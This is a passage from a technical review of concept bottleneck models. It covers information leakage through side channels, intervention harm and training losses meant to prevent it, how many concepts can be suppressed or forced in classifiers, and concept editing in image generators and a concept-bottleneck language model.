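The model with output ĉ + z nearly meets both conditions, even though correcting its concepts only makes its predictions worse. It meets sufficiency exactly, because c determines y, and it comes close to meeting localisation. Suppose c is 1 half of the time and the concept predictor is wrong on a random 10% of images. The true concept then gives 1 bit of information about y, and ĉ gives 0.9 bits once z is known.

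Espinosa Zarlenga himself writes that benign leakage doesn't guarantee useful edits. Both conditions describe where information is, while the effect of an edit also depends on what the head does with it. He regards them as necessary for a model that is both accurate and responsive to edits, and he relies on a training loss to get the head to cooperate:

L_int = E[ L(f(c, z), y) ]

This is the task loss after all the named concepts are set to their true values, and training adds it to the usual task and concept losses. It equals 0.1 in the ĉ + z model, so training would push the side channel away from y − ĉ.

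He proves that minimising L_int maximises sufficiency, assuming mainly that the head is flexible enough and that an edit changes only the concept units. With cross-entropy as the task loss, the lowest loss the head can reach is H(y | c, z), which equals H(y | c) − I(y; z | c). The first term depends only on the data, so the only way to lower this minimum is to put more of the information about y that c lacks into z.

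He has no such proof for localisation. He hypothesises that it is a by-product of training, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. The edits in L_int write the true value of each concept into its own unit, so it is simpler for the head to use that unit than for the network to encode the same concept again elsewhere.

His experiments support this. He trained a hybrid CBM with 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled units, and compared it with an independently trained CBM that had the same concepts but no unlabelled units. With L_int, the hybrid classified 73.3% of the birds correctly before any edit, against 47.6% for the independent CBM. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The hybrid's accuracy also rose as he corrected concepts, whereas corrections had not helped it without L_int.

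He also compared which units had the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.3 of the five with the independent CBM. Two independent CBMs with different random starts shared 4.5. Without L_int, the hybrid model's overlap with the independent CBM was only 2.0.

In another test, he trained a network with no concept loss but applied L_int to 22 of its units as if they were concepts. Correcting those units improved the network's accuracy, and the units came to track the concepts moderately well (80.8% on the ranking measure used above for IntCEM). Training on edits can evidently make a unit partly represent the concept it is edited as.

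These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model unresponsive to corrections. They are less informative about how far the named concepts explain the model's answers. In the weight comparison, most of the largest single weights belong to named concepts, but 500 smaller weights can add up to more. The hybrid's 26-point lead also shows that much of its accuracy came from outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage explains no more and is far less accurate.

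L_int also works less well when a model has nowhere to store the extra information during an edit. On an animal dataset with only nine concepts, jointly trained CBMs without a side channel were more accurate than independent ones at first, but correcting concepts lowered their accuracy because each correction overwrote some of the extra information.

### Intervention harm and the October reply

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, tested these ideas in October in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They point out that users will rarely check every concept in a model with hundreds of them, whereas L_int trains only for the case where every concept is correct.

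They define the intervention harm of correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

R_S is the average task loss when the concepts in S are set to their true values and the side channel is held fixed, and R_∅ is the average loss with no corrections. Harm is R_S − R_∅, so it is positive when corrections make predictions worse on average. For one fixed set of corrections, it is the negative of Laguna and colleagues' intervenability. Verghese and colleagues distinguish endpoint harm, measured after correcting every concept, from partial harm, measured after correcting only some.

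Their Theorem 1 shows that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when sufficiency and localisation hold arbitrarily closely. The proof constructs an example with one named concept C and one missing factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The right answer is C + b·U, where b is greater than 1. The concept predictor is wrong with probability p.

The side channel stores Z, which is 1 if the predicted concept and the missing factor U differ and 0 if they match. The head computes U by comparing Z with the concept value it receives, then outputs that value plus b times the computed U.

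Take b = 3, C = 1 and U = 1, so that the right answer is 4. The model predicts 0 for the concept, which differs from U, so Z is 1. From the concept value of 0 and the "differs" signal, the head correctly infers that U is 1 and outputs 0 + 3 = 3, for a squared error of 1. A user then corrects the concept to 1, but Z stays at 1. The head now infers that U is 0 and outputs 1 + 0 = 1, which raises the squared error to 9.

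With p = 0.1, the average squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, the error increases by (b² − 1)·p, so a large enough b makes the increase arbitrarily large, even if p is tiny. Localisation holds exactly in this example. The shortfall in sufficiency is the entropy of an event with probability p, which is 0.47 bits for p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits for p = 0.01, and approaches zero as p does.

The theorem doesn't cover a model that meets both conditions exactly, and the harm is unlimited because the missing factor can be given more and more weight in the answer. The theorem also formalises a limit that Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged. It doesn't show that L_int fails, since the example has a high loss after correction, which training on L_int would penalise. Experiments are needed to test whether L_int prevents harm in practice.

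### Penalising each harmful step

Verghese and colleagues add a second loss that covers the states between no corrections and all corrections. A program draws a random set S of concepts that a user has already corrected, and one further concept i. The loss is

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S) ]

where ℓ_S is the task loss on one image after correcting the concepts in S. If the next correction lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, the penalty is zero. If it raises the loss, the penalty equals the rise. In the ĉ + z model, with squared error as the loss, correcting a wrong concept would incur a penalty of 1. The penalty can change the head and the side channel but not the concept predictor, so training can't avoid it by distorting the concept predictions.

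The researchers first tried both losses on synthetic data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen missing ones. With only five named concepts, they could check all 32 combinations of corrections and all 120 orders. With neither loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. L_int removed the endpoint harm but left some partial harm. Adding L_mono cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone reduced endpoint harm less than L_int did.

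For the bird experiment, they drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 attributes that annotators had recorded for each photograph. Some sets were much more informative about the species than others. For each set, they trained three hybrid CBMs with a 32-unit side channel: one with neither loss, one with L_int, and one with both. They corrected the concepts in the same 512 random orders for every model.

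Without L_int or L_mono, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through at least one harmful state. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4% and the largest partial harm, averaged over the 80 sets, from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

Adding the losses did not reduce accuracy before edits, which was 77.9% without them, 78.2% with L_int alone and 78.1% with both. Concept predictions got slightly worse, with mean squared error rising from 0.141 without the losses to 0.156 with L_int alone and 0.146 with both.

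Harm was greater for less complete concept sets. A set one standard deviation less complete had only 0.13 standard deviations more endpoint harm, averaged over the three kinds of training. The link is statistically clear but explains little of the variation between models.

### How large is a harm of 0.0198?

The task loss here is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right species. A rise of 0.0198 multiplies that probability by e^(−0.0198), or 0.98, on a typical image. If it was 0.50 before the corrections, it would be 0.49 afterwards. The other values are smaller still:

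| Change in loss | Where it occurred | A probability of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| +0.0198 | Neither loss, all concepts corrected | 0.490 |
| −0.0019 | L_int, all concepts corrected | 0.501 |
| +0.0054 | L_int, worst state on the way | 0.497 |
| +0.0004 | Both losses, worst state on the way | 0.4998 |

Changes this small would rarely alter an answer if spread evenly over the images, but an average can hide a few serious failures. An average rise of 0.0054 over the 2,374 test images could also mean that the probability of the right species fell from 0.50 to 0.05 on about six birds and stayed the same on all the others. The difference between those two cases would matter a great deal in a medical model.

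The 91.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Verghese and colleagues count an order as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 above its starting value at any of the 49 states between the first correction and the last. The figure shows that rises above this tiny threshold are very common, but not how large they are or whether they occur in the first few corrections, where they would matter most. The researchers also note that real users won't correct concepts in random order, and that some of the random states may be implausible combinations, such as those produced by correcting only one of several related concepts.

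The benefit of the corrections was also tiny. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts raised a typical probability from 0.50 to only 0.501. Yet a simple classifier that used only the true concept values removed between 14% and 40% of the uncertainty about the species, depending on the set. The corrections probably helped so little because the side channel already supplied most of what they could add, though mistakes in the annotators' labels may also have contributed.

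A model can pass a test for harmful corrections even if its concepts have no effect on its output. For example, L_int and L_mono would both be zero for a model that outputs z alone and has learned z = y. The first section's test, which sets concepts to deliberately wrong values, would reveal such a model, as it did with the hybrid CBMs of 2022.

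## How many concepts can be suppressed or forced in a classifier

Corrections end once every concept value is true, but suppression and forcing can continue until the output is unrelated to the input. The number of edits needed to reach that point depends heavily on the model. In a video classifier from 2025, suppressing the most influential concept changed 40% to 50% of predictions, and suppressing the top four changed 86% to 97%. In a bird classifier from 2026, deleting the ten most influential of 112 concepts and updating the model to match lowered its score by only about 3%. These counts don't set a general limit, because they depend on how many concepts each class uses and whether anyone refits the model after the edits.

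### Suppressing concepts one after another

The usual test ranks concepts by contribution, which is the weight times the activation, then sets the top k to zero and reruns the head. Suppressing k random concepts for comparison shows how much of the effect comes from the choice of concepts. To find out when the predicted class changes, one should calculate contributions using the winning class's weight minus the rival's, because a concept that supports both classes equally adds nothing to the winner's lead.

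Suppose six concepts contribute +1.6, +1.1, +0.7, +0.4, −0.5 and −0.3 to the predicted class's lead over one other class, and the bias (the head's constant term) adds −0.2. The lead is then 2.8. Suppressing the top concept reduces it to 1.2, the top two to 0.1, and the top three to −0.6, so the third suppression changes the prediction.

Suppressing concepts at random is much slower. The six contributions add up to 3.0, so each random suppression lowers the lead by 0.5 on average. The average lead is still 0.3 after five suppressions and falls below zero only after all six. Results vary between draws, but only two of the 20 possible sets of three concepts flip the answer.

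A flipped answer is the mildest of three possible end points. It affects one input, and the new answer may still be a sensible second choice. Accuracy over a whole test set can also fall to chance, the level of guessing. Finally, the output can become the same for every input. This always happens in a plain CBM once all the concepts are at zero, because only the bias is left. In the example, the rival then wins by 0.2 for every input. The output need not become constant in a model with a side channel or with embeddings that the network computes from the image, since information about the input still reaches the output.

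A constant output can also come much sooner. Take a head that separates waterbirds from landbirds with the score

score for waterbird = 2·lake + 1·beak − 1.5

where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Suppressing "lake" in every photograph leaves beak − 1.5, which is negative for any beak, so the model calls every bird a landbird. The beak still tells the two kinds apart, but it can't make up for the 2 points that "lake" used to add. If we instead set "lake" to an average value of 0.5, the score becomes beak − 0.5 and the model decides by the beak.

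### Four concepts in a video classifier

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Concepts in Motion*, report the most detailed counts, for a video classifier called MoTIF. It cuts a video into short windows and uses a CLIP-type model to score how well each window matches each concept name. An attention step then updates each concept's activation using the same concept's values in the other windows. A linear head scores the classes in every window, and a soft maximum combines the window scores:

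video score = ln Σ e^(window score)

The attention step keeps the concepts separate, so editing one has almost no effect on the others. When Knab and colleagues slightly raised one concept's input, the other concepts changed on average by 0.14% as much as the edited one did.

The suppression tests used two video datasets, Breakfast, which has ten kinds of cooking activity, and HMDB51, which has 51 kinds of human action. Each video had its own ranking of the concepts. The table shows the share of predictions that stayed the same.

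| Dataset | What they set to zero | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | Top k concepts, in all windows | 49.6% | 22.9% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Breakfast | k random concepts, in all windows | 97.2% | 95.0% | 93.7% | 90.9% |
| Breakfast | Top k activations, each in one window | 95.4% | 93.3% | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| Breakfast | Everything in the top k windows | 86.6% | 77.5% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
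| Breakfast | Everything in k random windows | 98.6% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| HMDB51 | Top k concepts, in all windows | 60.3% | 37.4% | 23.8% | 14.2% |
| HMDB51 | k random concepts, in all windows | 97.5% | 95.9% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| HMDB51 | Top k activations, each in one window | 93.4% | 89.2% | 85.2% | 80.9% |
| HMDB51 | Everything in the top k windows | 87.5% | 80.1% | 73.1% | 67.4% |
| HMDB51 | Everything in k random windows | 96.3% | 94.7% | 91.8% | 88.6% |

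Suppressing the top four concepts leaves only 2.8% of predictions on Breakfast unchanged. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would match the original prediction 10% of the time. The rate is below chance because the edit removes the evidence for the original class specifically, and the prediction probably moves to a runner-up that still partly fits the video. In one HMDB51 clip of a person shooting a bow, suppressing the concept "bow" changed the prediction to "run".

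The comparison with random concepts is an easier test than it looks. Training penalises large weights and activations, so many concepts contribute very little to the prediction for a given video, and a random draw mostly picks those. Suppressing the largest contributions also necessarily lowers the winning class's score more than suppressing random ones. This would be true even if the concept names were shuffled, so a later section covers controls for meaning. The table does measure how concentrated the evidence is, and for about half of the Breakfast videos a single concept decides the answer.

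Removing whole windows has less effect than suppressing a concept, partly because of the soft maximum. If the winning class scores 5 and a rival scores 4 in each of three windows, their video scores are 6.10 and 5.10. Blanking one window, so that both classes score 0 there, lowers the video scores to 5.70 and 4.70, and the lead stays at about 1. Suppressing a concept that adds 2 to the winning class's score in every window lowers its video score to 4.10, so the rival wins with 5.10.

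Four windows are also a smaller share of a typical Breakfast video (roughly 6%) than of a typical HMDB51 clip (roughly a third), because the training videos average about 65 windows in Breakfast and 12.5 in HMDB51. This makes the Breakfast result more striking, since blanking the most influential 6% of a typical video changed 27% of predictions.

Knab and colleagues also measured how many edits it takes to correct a mistake. For each dataset, they took 30 misclassified videos whose correct class was among the model's top five predictions and changed up to k concepts by hand. The table shows the share of videos that the model then classified correctly.

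| Dataset | Where the edits applied | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | All windows | 20% | 47% | 57% | 80% |
| Breakfast | Single windows | 3% | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| HMDB51 | All windows | 47% | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| HMDB51 | Single windows | 10% | 23% | 27% | 30% |

With 30 videos per dataset, the difference between 80% and 83% is one video. These cases were also comparatively easy, because the correct class's score was already close to the highest.

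A high repair rate doesn't mean that the edited concepts were wrong, because an editor who knows the right class can pick whichever concept moves the output towards it. One repair does look like a real correction. MoTIF mistook a person applying lipstick for someone shaving, and "barber chair" was active because the person was seated. Setting that concept to zero gave the right answer. But an editor could also push a right answer towards a wrong class, and measuring how often four edits can do that would show how much of the 80% is correction and how much is control over the output.

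### The number of concepts a class uses

Suppose two models each give the winning class a lead of 3.0. In the first, five concepts contribute 0.6 each, and in the second, fifty contribute 0.06 each. Suppressing five concepts removes the whole lead in the first model but leaves 2.7 in the second. The number of edited concepts, k, therefore means little unless we also know how many concepts contribute to the lead.

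Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, define a measure of this, the number of effective concepts (NEC). It counts the non-zero weights in a linear head and averages over the classes:

NEC = (1/C) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

C is the number of classes, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i, and the bracket is 1 if the weight isn't zero and 0 otherwise. A head whose three classes use four, five and six concepts has an NEC of 5. In such a model, suppressing five well-chosen concepts removes all the evidence for a typical class, even if the full list has hundreds of entries. NEC is only a rough guide for a single image because it treats tiny and large weights alike and ignores activations, even though a concept with a large weight contributes nothing if its activation is zero.

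In another suppression test, on the bird images, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class, set the rest to zero, and counted how many predictions changed. The figure was 49.2% for Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free CBM, 81.4% for LaBo, and 98.3% for LM4CV. LaBo and LM4CV are two other designs that take their concepts from language models. A screen that lists the top five concepts for a prediction would therefore leave out evidence that often decides the answer, and a user who suppressed all five might find that the prediction stays the same.

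In the paper's own model, VLG-CBM, only 0.12% of predictions changed. This was close to guaranteed, because training to an NEC of 5 had left almost nothing to remove. The restriction barely reduced accuracy. With an ordinary image network, VLG-CBM classified 75.79% of the birds correctly at an NEC of 5, compared with an average of 75.82% over six NEC settings from 5 to 30.

A fast decline in accuracy under suppression does not by itself show that the concepts matter. In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argued that a model without leakage should lose accuracy quickly as its most important concepts are removed. They tested this on small photographs in 100 classes and on flowers in 102. A linear model with random, meaningless "concepts" still had about 20% accuracy on the photographs and 90% on the flowers after losing its top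 10%. Their list had 30 concepts per class before any overlap between classes, so 10% could be as many as 300 concepts. Their own model, SupCBM, which adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of concepts for each class, declined fastest.

The flower result is a warning that a classifier can tolerate hundreds of suppressions because its concepts mean nothing. But a fast decline in accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. Srivastava and colleagues point out that accuracy reaches its minimum once all the contributing concepts are suppressed, so it will fall faster in a head that uses fewer concepts, whatever they mean.

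A baseline in the VLG-CBM paper shows that a small NEC doesn't settle the matter either. The baseline has random weights in its concept layer and a head limited to an NEC of 5. With CLIP as the image network, it reached 25.4% accuracy on the birds, against 60.4% for VLG-CBM. With the ordinary image network, it still reached 68.9%, seven points below VLG-CBM and 15 points above the label-free CBM. Suppressing five "concepts" per class would ruin this random model's accuracy too.

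### Removing a concept for every input

The tests so far either choose new concepts to suppress for each input or leave the rest of the model unchanged. An expert who thinks a concept is misleading will want to remove it permanently. With a linear head, deleting the concept gives the same output as setting it to zero for every input, because its weight then multiplies zero. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) state this as a lemma in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* and build on it.

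In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to edit two kinds of model by removing concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. PIP-Net, which had roughly 100 to 200 concepts, learns recurring image patches as its concepts. The post-hoc CBM, which had roughly 10 to 30, uses CLIP to score images against a list of phrases. Both image sets, Waterbirds and MetaShift, have a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can classify most images correctly from the background alone.

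The table gives accuracy on the group of images the model classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds on land. "Retrained" means the researchers trained the model further on the same images after the removal. CBDebug is their own retraining method.

| Model and images | Original | Concepts removed | Removed and retrained | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
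| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but seriously damaged the post-hoc CBM, though the damage varied by about 15 points between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that a model with only 10 to 30 concepts relies on the dominant shortcut and has little else to use once it is removed. They may well be right, but the two models differ in much more than how many concepts they have.

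When a language model chose the concepts to remove from the post-hoc CBM, worst-group accuracy fell to 2.5% on Waterbirds but only to 79.6% on MetaShift. On celebrity photographs, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 19.9%. The usual task with these photographs has two classes, so 19.9% is far worse than guessing and suggests that the model gave nearly every photograph the same answer. The "lake" example shows how this can happen while useful concepts remain. Removing several concepts that all favour one class tips the scores towards the other. Retraining the head can fix such a shift, which would help explain why retraining raised the post-hoc CBM's results in the table from 13.9% to 33.2% and from 73.9% to 84.4%.

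But retraining on the same images also restores the shortcut. In the post-hoc CBM, "forest" and "tree" were among the top concepts for landbirds. After these were removed and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, "bamboo" was among the top concepts instead.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why a deleted concept is so easy to replace. If each concept activation is a random weighted sum of d numbers from the image network, then d such concepts are enough for a linear head to match any linear classifier that uses those d numbers directly. By the same reasoning, a model that computes 600 concepts from 512 numbers could lose 88 concepts, and a refitted head could do exactly as well as before, as long as none of the remaining 512 concepts can be calculated from the others. So deleting a concept, for example because it is discriminatory, may leave all of its information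 in the model.

CBDebug tries to break the link between the removed concepts and the label. It first records how active the removed concepts are in each training image. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish real pairs of activations and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. Retraining weights each image by η/(1 − η), where η is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the image's pair is shuffled.

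Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Shuffling would raise the share of waterbirds on land from 2.5% of the real images to 25%, so η is 0.91 and each one counts ten times. It would lower the share of waterbirds on water from 47.5% to 25%, so each of those counts about half. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the label. CBDebug also blends pictures of the removed concepts into images that fit the shortcut, without changing their labels.

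The method had the highest worst-group accuracy in three of the four rows. On Waterbirds with the post-hoc CBM, the weights alone did slightly better (55.6%), but both results varied by about 15 points between sessions.

Lin and colleagues address the cost of retraining. They estimate what the parameters would have been if the model had never had the concept, using a single correction to the existing ones:

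new parameters ≈ old parameters − H⁻¹ · (slope of the loss without the concept)

H describes how the loss curves around the old parameters. They apply this update first to the concept predictor and then to the head, whose inputs have changed. The lemma lets them keep a row of zeros in place of the deleted concept, so the old and new models have the same number of parameters. They report that updating the bird model took 0.65 minutes, compared with 86 minutes for full retraining.

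They also used the method to rank the 112 bird concepts by their effect on the model. Deleting the ten most influential lowered the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, from about 0.780 to just under 0.755. Deleting the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005. In both tests, the method's estimate stayed within 0.005 of the score from full retraining.

Four suppressions changed nearly every prediction in MoTIF, while ten deletions caused a loss of about 0.025 in Lin and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments used different methods. Knab and colleagues chose the four worst concepts for each video and left the head unchanged, whereas Lin and colleagues deleted the same ten concepts for every bird and let the rest of the model adjust. The bird attributes also overlap a great deal because every bird of a species has the same labels, so the remaining 102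 can still identify most species.

### Forcing concepts to be present

Suppression can go no further once a class has lost all the concepts it uses, but forcing can continue as long as the head has other concepts that favour a rival. In the six-concept example, suppose the rival also has several absent concepts that would each add 0.9 to its score. Forcing them one at a time lowers the winner's lead from 2.8 to 1.9, 1.0, 0.1 and −0.8, so the fourth changes the prediction to the rival.

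A linear head adds up the weights of those four concepts whether or not they can occur together. It sums the weights of "all black" and "all white" wings just as it sums those of "black wings" and "long beak". *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists unpredictable interventions and the assumption that concepts are independent as two of the five main limitations of CBMs with labelled concepts. The survey treats these as separate problems, but forcing several concepts at once can run into both.

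Contradictions quickly become likely as more concepts are forced at random. If the 112 bird attributes formed 28 groups of four, and only one attribute in each group could be true, two randomly forced attributes would contradict each other less than 3% of the time. With five, the chance of at least one contradiction would be 25%, and with eight it would be 57%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the real groups differ in size and some birds have wings of two colours. Concepts chosen because they all point to the same species will clash less often, since they describe a bird that exists.

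None of the suppression studies above reports separately how many concepts a user can force. The closest result is from the ImageNet experiment in the first section, which varied how strongly concepts were forced, not how many. Forcing them too strongly lowered accuracy even when the concepts were present in the image.

A fair count would treat each group as one edit, with one attribute set to "present" and the others to "absent". This avoids contradictions within a group, though not between groups. It also limits forcing in a plain CBM to 28 edits. Once a user has set all 28 groups, the head receives no information from the photograph, so the output is the same for every bird, however plausible the forced description is.

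## Editing concepts in image and text generators

Setting every concept in a plain classifier determines its answer, but a generator has to produce much more than its named concepts describe. A list of 40 attributes such as "male" and "smiling" fits many different faces. Generators with a concept layer therefore usually have a side channel for everything the concepts leave out, and there is no single correct output to compare an edited one with.

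One can check whether the concept appears or disappears as intended, whether the rest of the output stays the same, and whether the result is still coherent. An edit needs to pass all three checks, because a failed edit can easily pass two. Suppose someone forces "smiling" on a generated face. A generator that always returned the same smiling face would produce a smile and a good picture, but of a different person. One that ignored the edit would keep the person and the picture quality but add no smile. One that pasted a smiling mouth onto a head in profile would add the smile and keep the rest, but the picture would be incoherent.

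### Image generators

In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) inserted a concept layer into three kinds of image generator that can turn random noise into an image: generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders (VAEs) and diffusion models.

The concept layer works like that of a concept embedding model but adds a vector, the unknown embedding, as a side channel. When a user edits a concept's probability, the later layers generate a new image from the changed concept vector and the unknown embedding.

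Training minimises

L_task + α·L_concept + β·L_orth

The first two terms are the generator's usual loss and the concept loss. L_orth, the orthogonality loss, is the average of |cos(wᵢ, u)| over all concepts i, where wᵢ is the mixture of a concept's "present" and "absent" vectors and u is the unknown embedding. It is zero when u is at right angles to every wᵢ, and it is meant to stop u from duplicating the concepts.

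But u can be at right angles to the concept vector and still carry the same information. Suppose the vector for "smiling" is (1, 0) and u is (0, 1) when the face smiles, and they are (−1, 0) and (0, −1) when it doesn't. The cosine is always 0, so the loss is as low as it can be, yet u still shows whether the face smiles. The later layers could take the smile from u and ignore the concept.

To measure how well edits work, Ismail and colleagues trained classifiers that detected each concept in real photographs with at least 98% accuracy. For each concept, they generated images until they had 1,000 in which the classifier did not detect it. They then turned the concept on, regenerated those images and measured the share in which the classifier now detected it, which they call steerability. The standard generators in the table receive the desired concepts by other common methods, such as an extra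 input.

| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with concept layer | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Best standard GAN | 18.5% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Diffusion model with concept layer | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| Best standard diffusion model | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| VAE with concept layer | 10.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% |
| Standard VAE | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% |

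The concept layer did better in every comparison, but even the best model failed to add the concept about three-quarters of the time. The test covers only forcing and doesn't measure whether the rest of the image stayed the same.

Ismail and colleagues measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Adding the concept layer barely changed the FID, which went from 9.0 to 9.1 for a GAN, from 9.1 to 9.3 for a diffusion model and from 8.4 to 8.2 for a VAE. These scores come from 40,000 random samples, and the researchers describe no edits to them. The scores are therefore good evidence that the layer does little harm to unedited images, but they don't show whether edited images look equally good.

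Without the orthogonality loss, the GAN's steerability on the eight face concepts fell from 25.6% to 19.9%, so the loss helps even though it can't rule out a copy. Without the unknown embedding, steerability fell further, to 16.5%, and FID rose to 44.1. The drop in steerability is surprising, because edits should work better without a side channel to counteract them. The concept vectors probably had to encode the rest of the picture too, so changing one altered much more than its concept. The poor images may also have confused the classifiers.

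Later work raised the success rate considerably. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) added concept layers to existing generators, which avoids training new ones and labelling real images. With the best GAN versions, 49.3% of edits succeeded on the birds, 59.9% on the eight face concepts and 58.3% on all 40. The low rates of 2024 were therefore not inherent to concept layers, although at least four in ten edits still failed.

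### A language model with concept neurons

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a concept layer to Llama3-8B, an openly available language model, to make a model called CB-LLM. Llama's internal representation of the text so far feeds two parallel layers. One has a neuron for each named concept, with negative values set to zero. The other has unsupervised neurons, which have no names and serve as the side channel. A final linear layer combines both to score every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

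Each model's named concepts were the class labels of one of four datasets: positive and negative for film reviews, the same two for business reviews, four topics for news, and 14 kinds of article for an encyclopedia.

With so few concepts, the final layer could easily take the topic from the unsupervised neurons and ignore the concept neurons. Sun and colleagues use adversarial training to prevent this. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unsupervised neurons, while training adjusts those neurons so that the classifier gives every concept the same probability. The loss for the neurons is

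Σ p·ln p

where p is the classifier's probability for each concept. With four news topics, the loss is 0 when the classifier is certain and −1.39 when each topic gets 0.25, so minimising it removes the information that the classifier was using. A linear classifier can miss information that several neurons encode jointly. This matters less than it usually would, because the final layer is also linear.

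To edit the text, Sun and colleagues set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0. They then generated passages of 100 tokens without a prompt and used a separate classifier to check whether each passage belonged to the chosen class. Steerability in this table is the share of passages that did. The "chance" column is the rate for picking a class at random.

| Dataset | Chance | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
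|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Business reviews | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| News | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia | 7% | 21% | 76% |

Without adversarial training, steerability was close to chance for film reviews but two to three times chance for news and encyclopedia articles. Sun and colleagues describe these results as close to random, but the concept neurons evidently had some influence already. Adversarial training added 25 to 55 percentage points. The results also depend on the base model. On news, steerability was 90% with Llama2-13B but 62% with Mistral-7B.

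The researchers measure fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model, here the original Llama3-8B, predicts a text. A perplexity of 13 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 13 equally likely tokens.

| Dataset | CB-LLM without adversarial training | CB-LLM with adversarial training | Ordinary fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 59.2 | 116.2 | 84.7 |
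| Business reviews | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 17.9 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia | 35.1 | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Sun and colleagues consider these differences unimportant, because the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can quickly rise to around 500. But they don't say whether they set any neurons when generating these texts. The ordinary Llama has no concept neurons to set, so a like-for-like comparison would use unedited text from every model. The table therefore can't show that CB-LLM stays fluent with a neuron at 100. Even low perplexity on edited text wouldn't prove fluency, since text that repeats one phrase over and over is also very predictable.

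The researchers checked for side effects more directly in a version of CB-LLM that classifies text. Deleting the concept "overpriced" changed the prediction for 2,726 business reviews from negative to positive. According to another language model, 79% of these reviews complained about the price. In the remaining 564, the concept's neuron may have responded to something else, or the other model may have missed the complaint.

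They also trained a chatbot with one neuron that makes replies benign and another that makes them toxic. Setting these neurons produced the intended kind of reply 91% of the time. An operator could use them to prevent toxic replies, but anyone with access could also use them to produce toxic ones.

### When the side channel restores the concept

An edit can fail because the side channel still carries the old value of the concept, as it does in hybrid classifiers. Suppose the lead of sports words over business words is

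lead = s + 4·u

where s is the sports neuron and u is an unsupervised neuron that is 1 in sports articles and −1 in business articles. In a business article, s is 0 and the lead is −4. If s normally goes no higher than 3, forcing it to 3 raises the lead only to −1, and the model continues to write about business. If adversarial training had removed the topic from u, so that u was 0, the same edit would give a lead of 3.

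A user could also outweigh the side channel by setting s to 100, which gives a lead of 96. The edit would then pass the first check, but the information in u would still contradict it, and s would be far outside its normal range.

In a text generator, earlier text can also bring back the old topic, because each new token depends on everything written before it. Sun and colleagues started without a prompt, so no earlier text on another topic worked against the edit. Turning a half-finished business article into a sports article would probably be harder, and their steerability figures don't cover that case.

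### When an edit leaves the range seen in training

The activation of 100 used in CB-LLM is probably well outside the range the final layer was trained on. The concept loss does little to push activations that high, because with four topics, an activation of 10 for one and 0 for the others already corresponds to a probability of 99.99%. But the final layer multiplies any activation by its weights, however large the activation is. If a token has a weight of 0.05 for the sports neuron, an activation of 10 multiplies its odds against a token with no weight by 1.6, and an activation of 100 multiplies them by 148. At a high enough activation, the tokens most typical of sport would become the most likely even where they make no grammatical sense.

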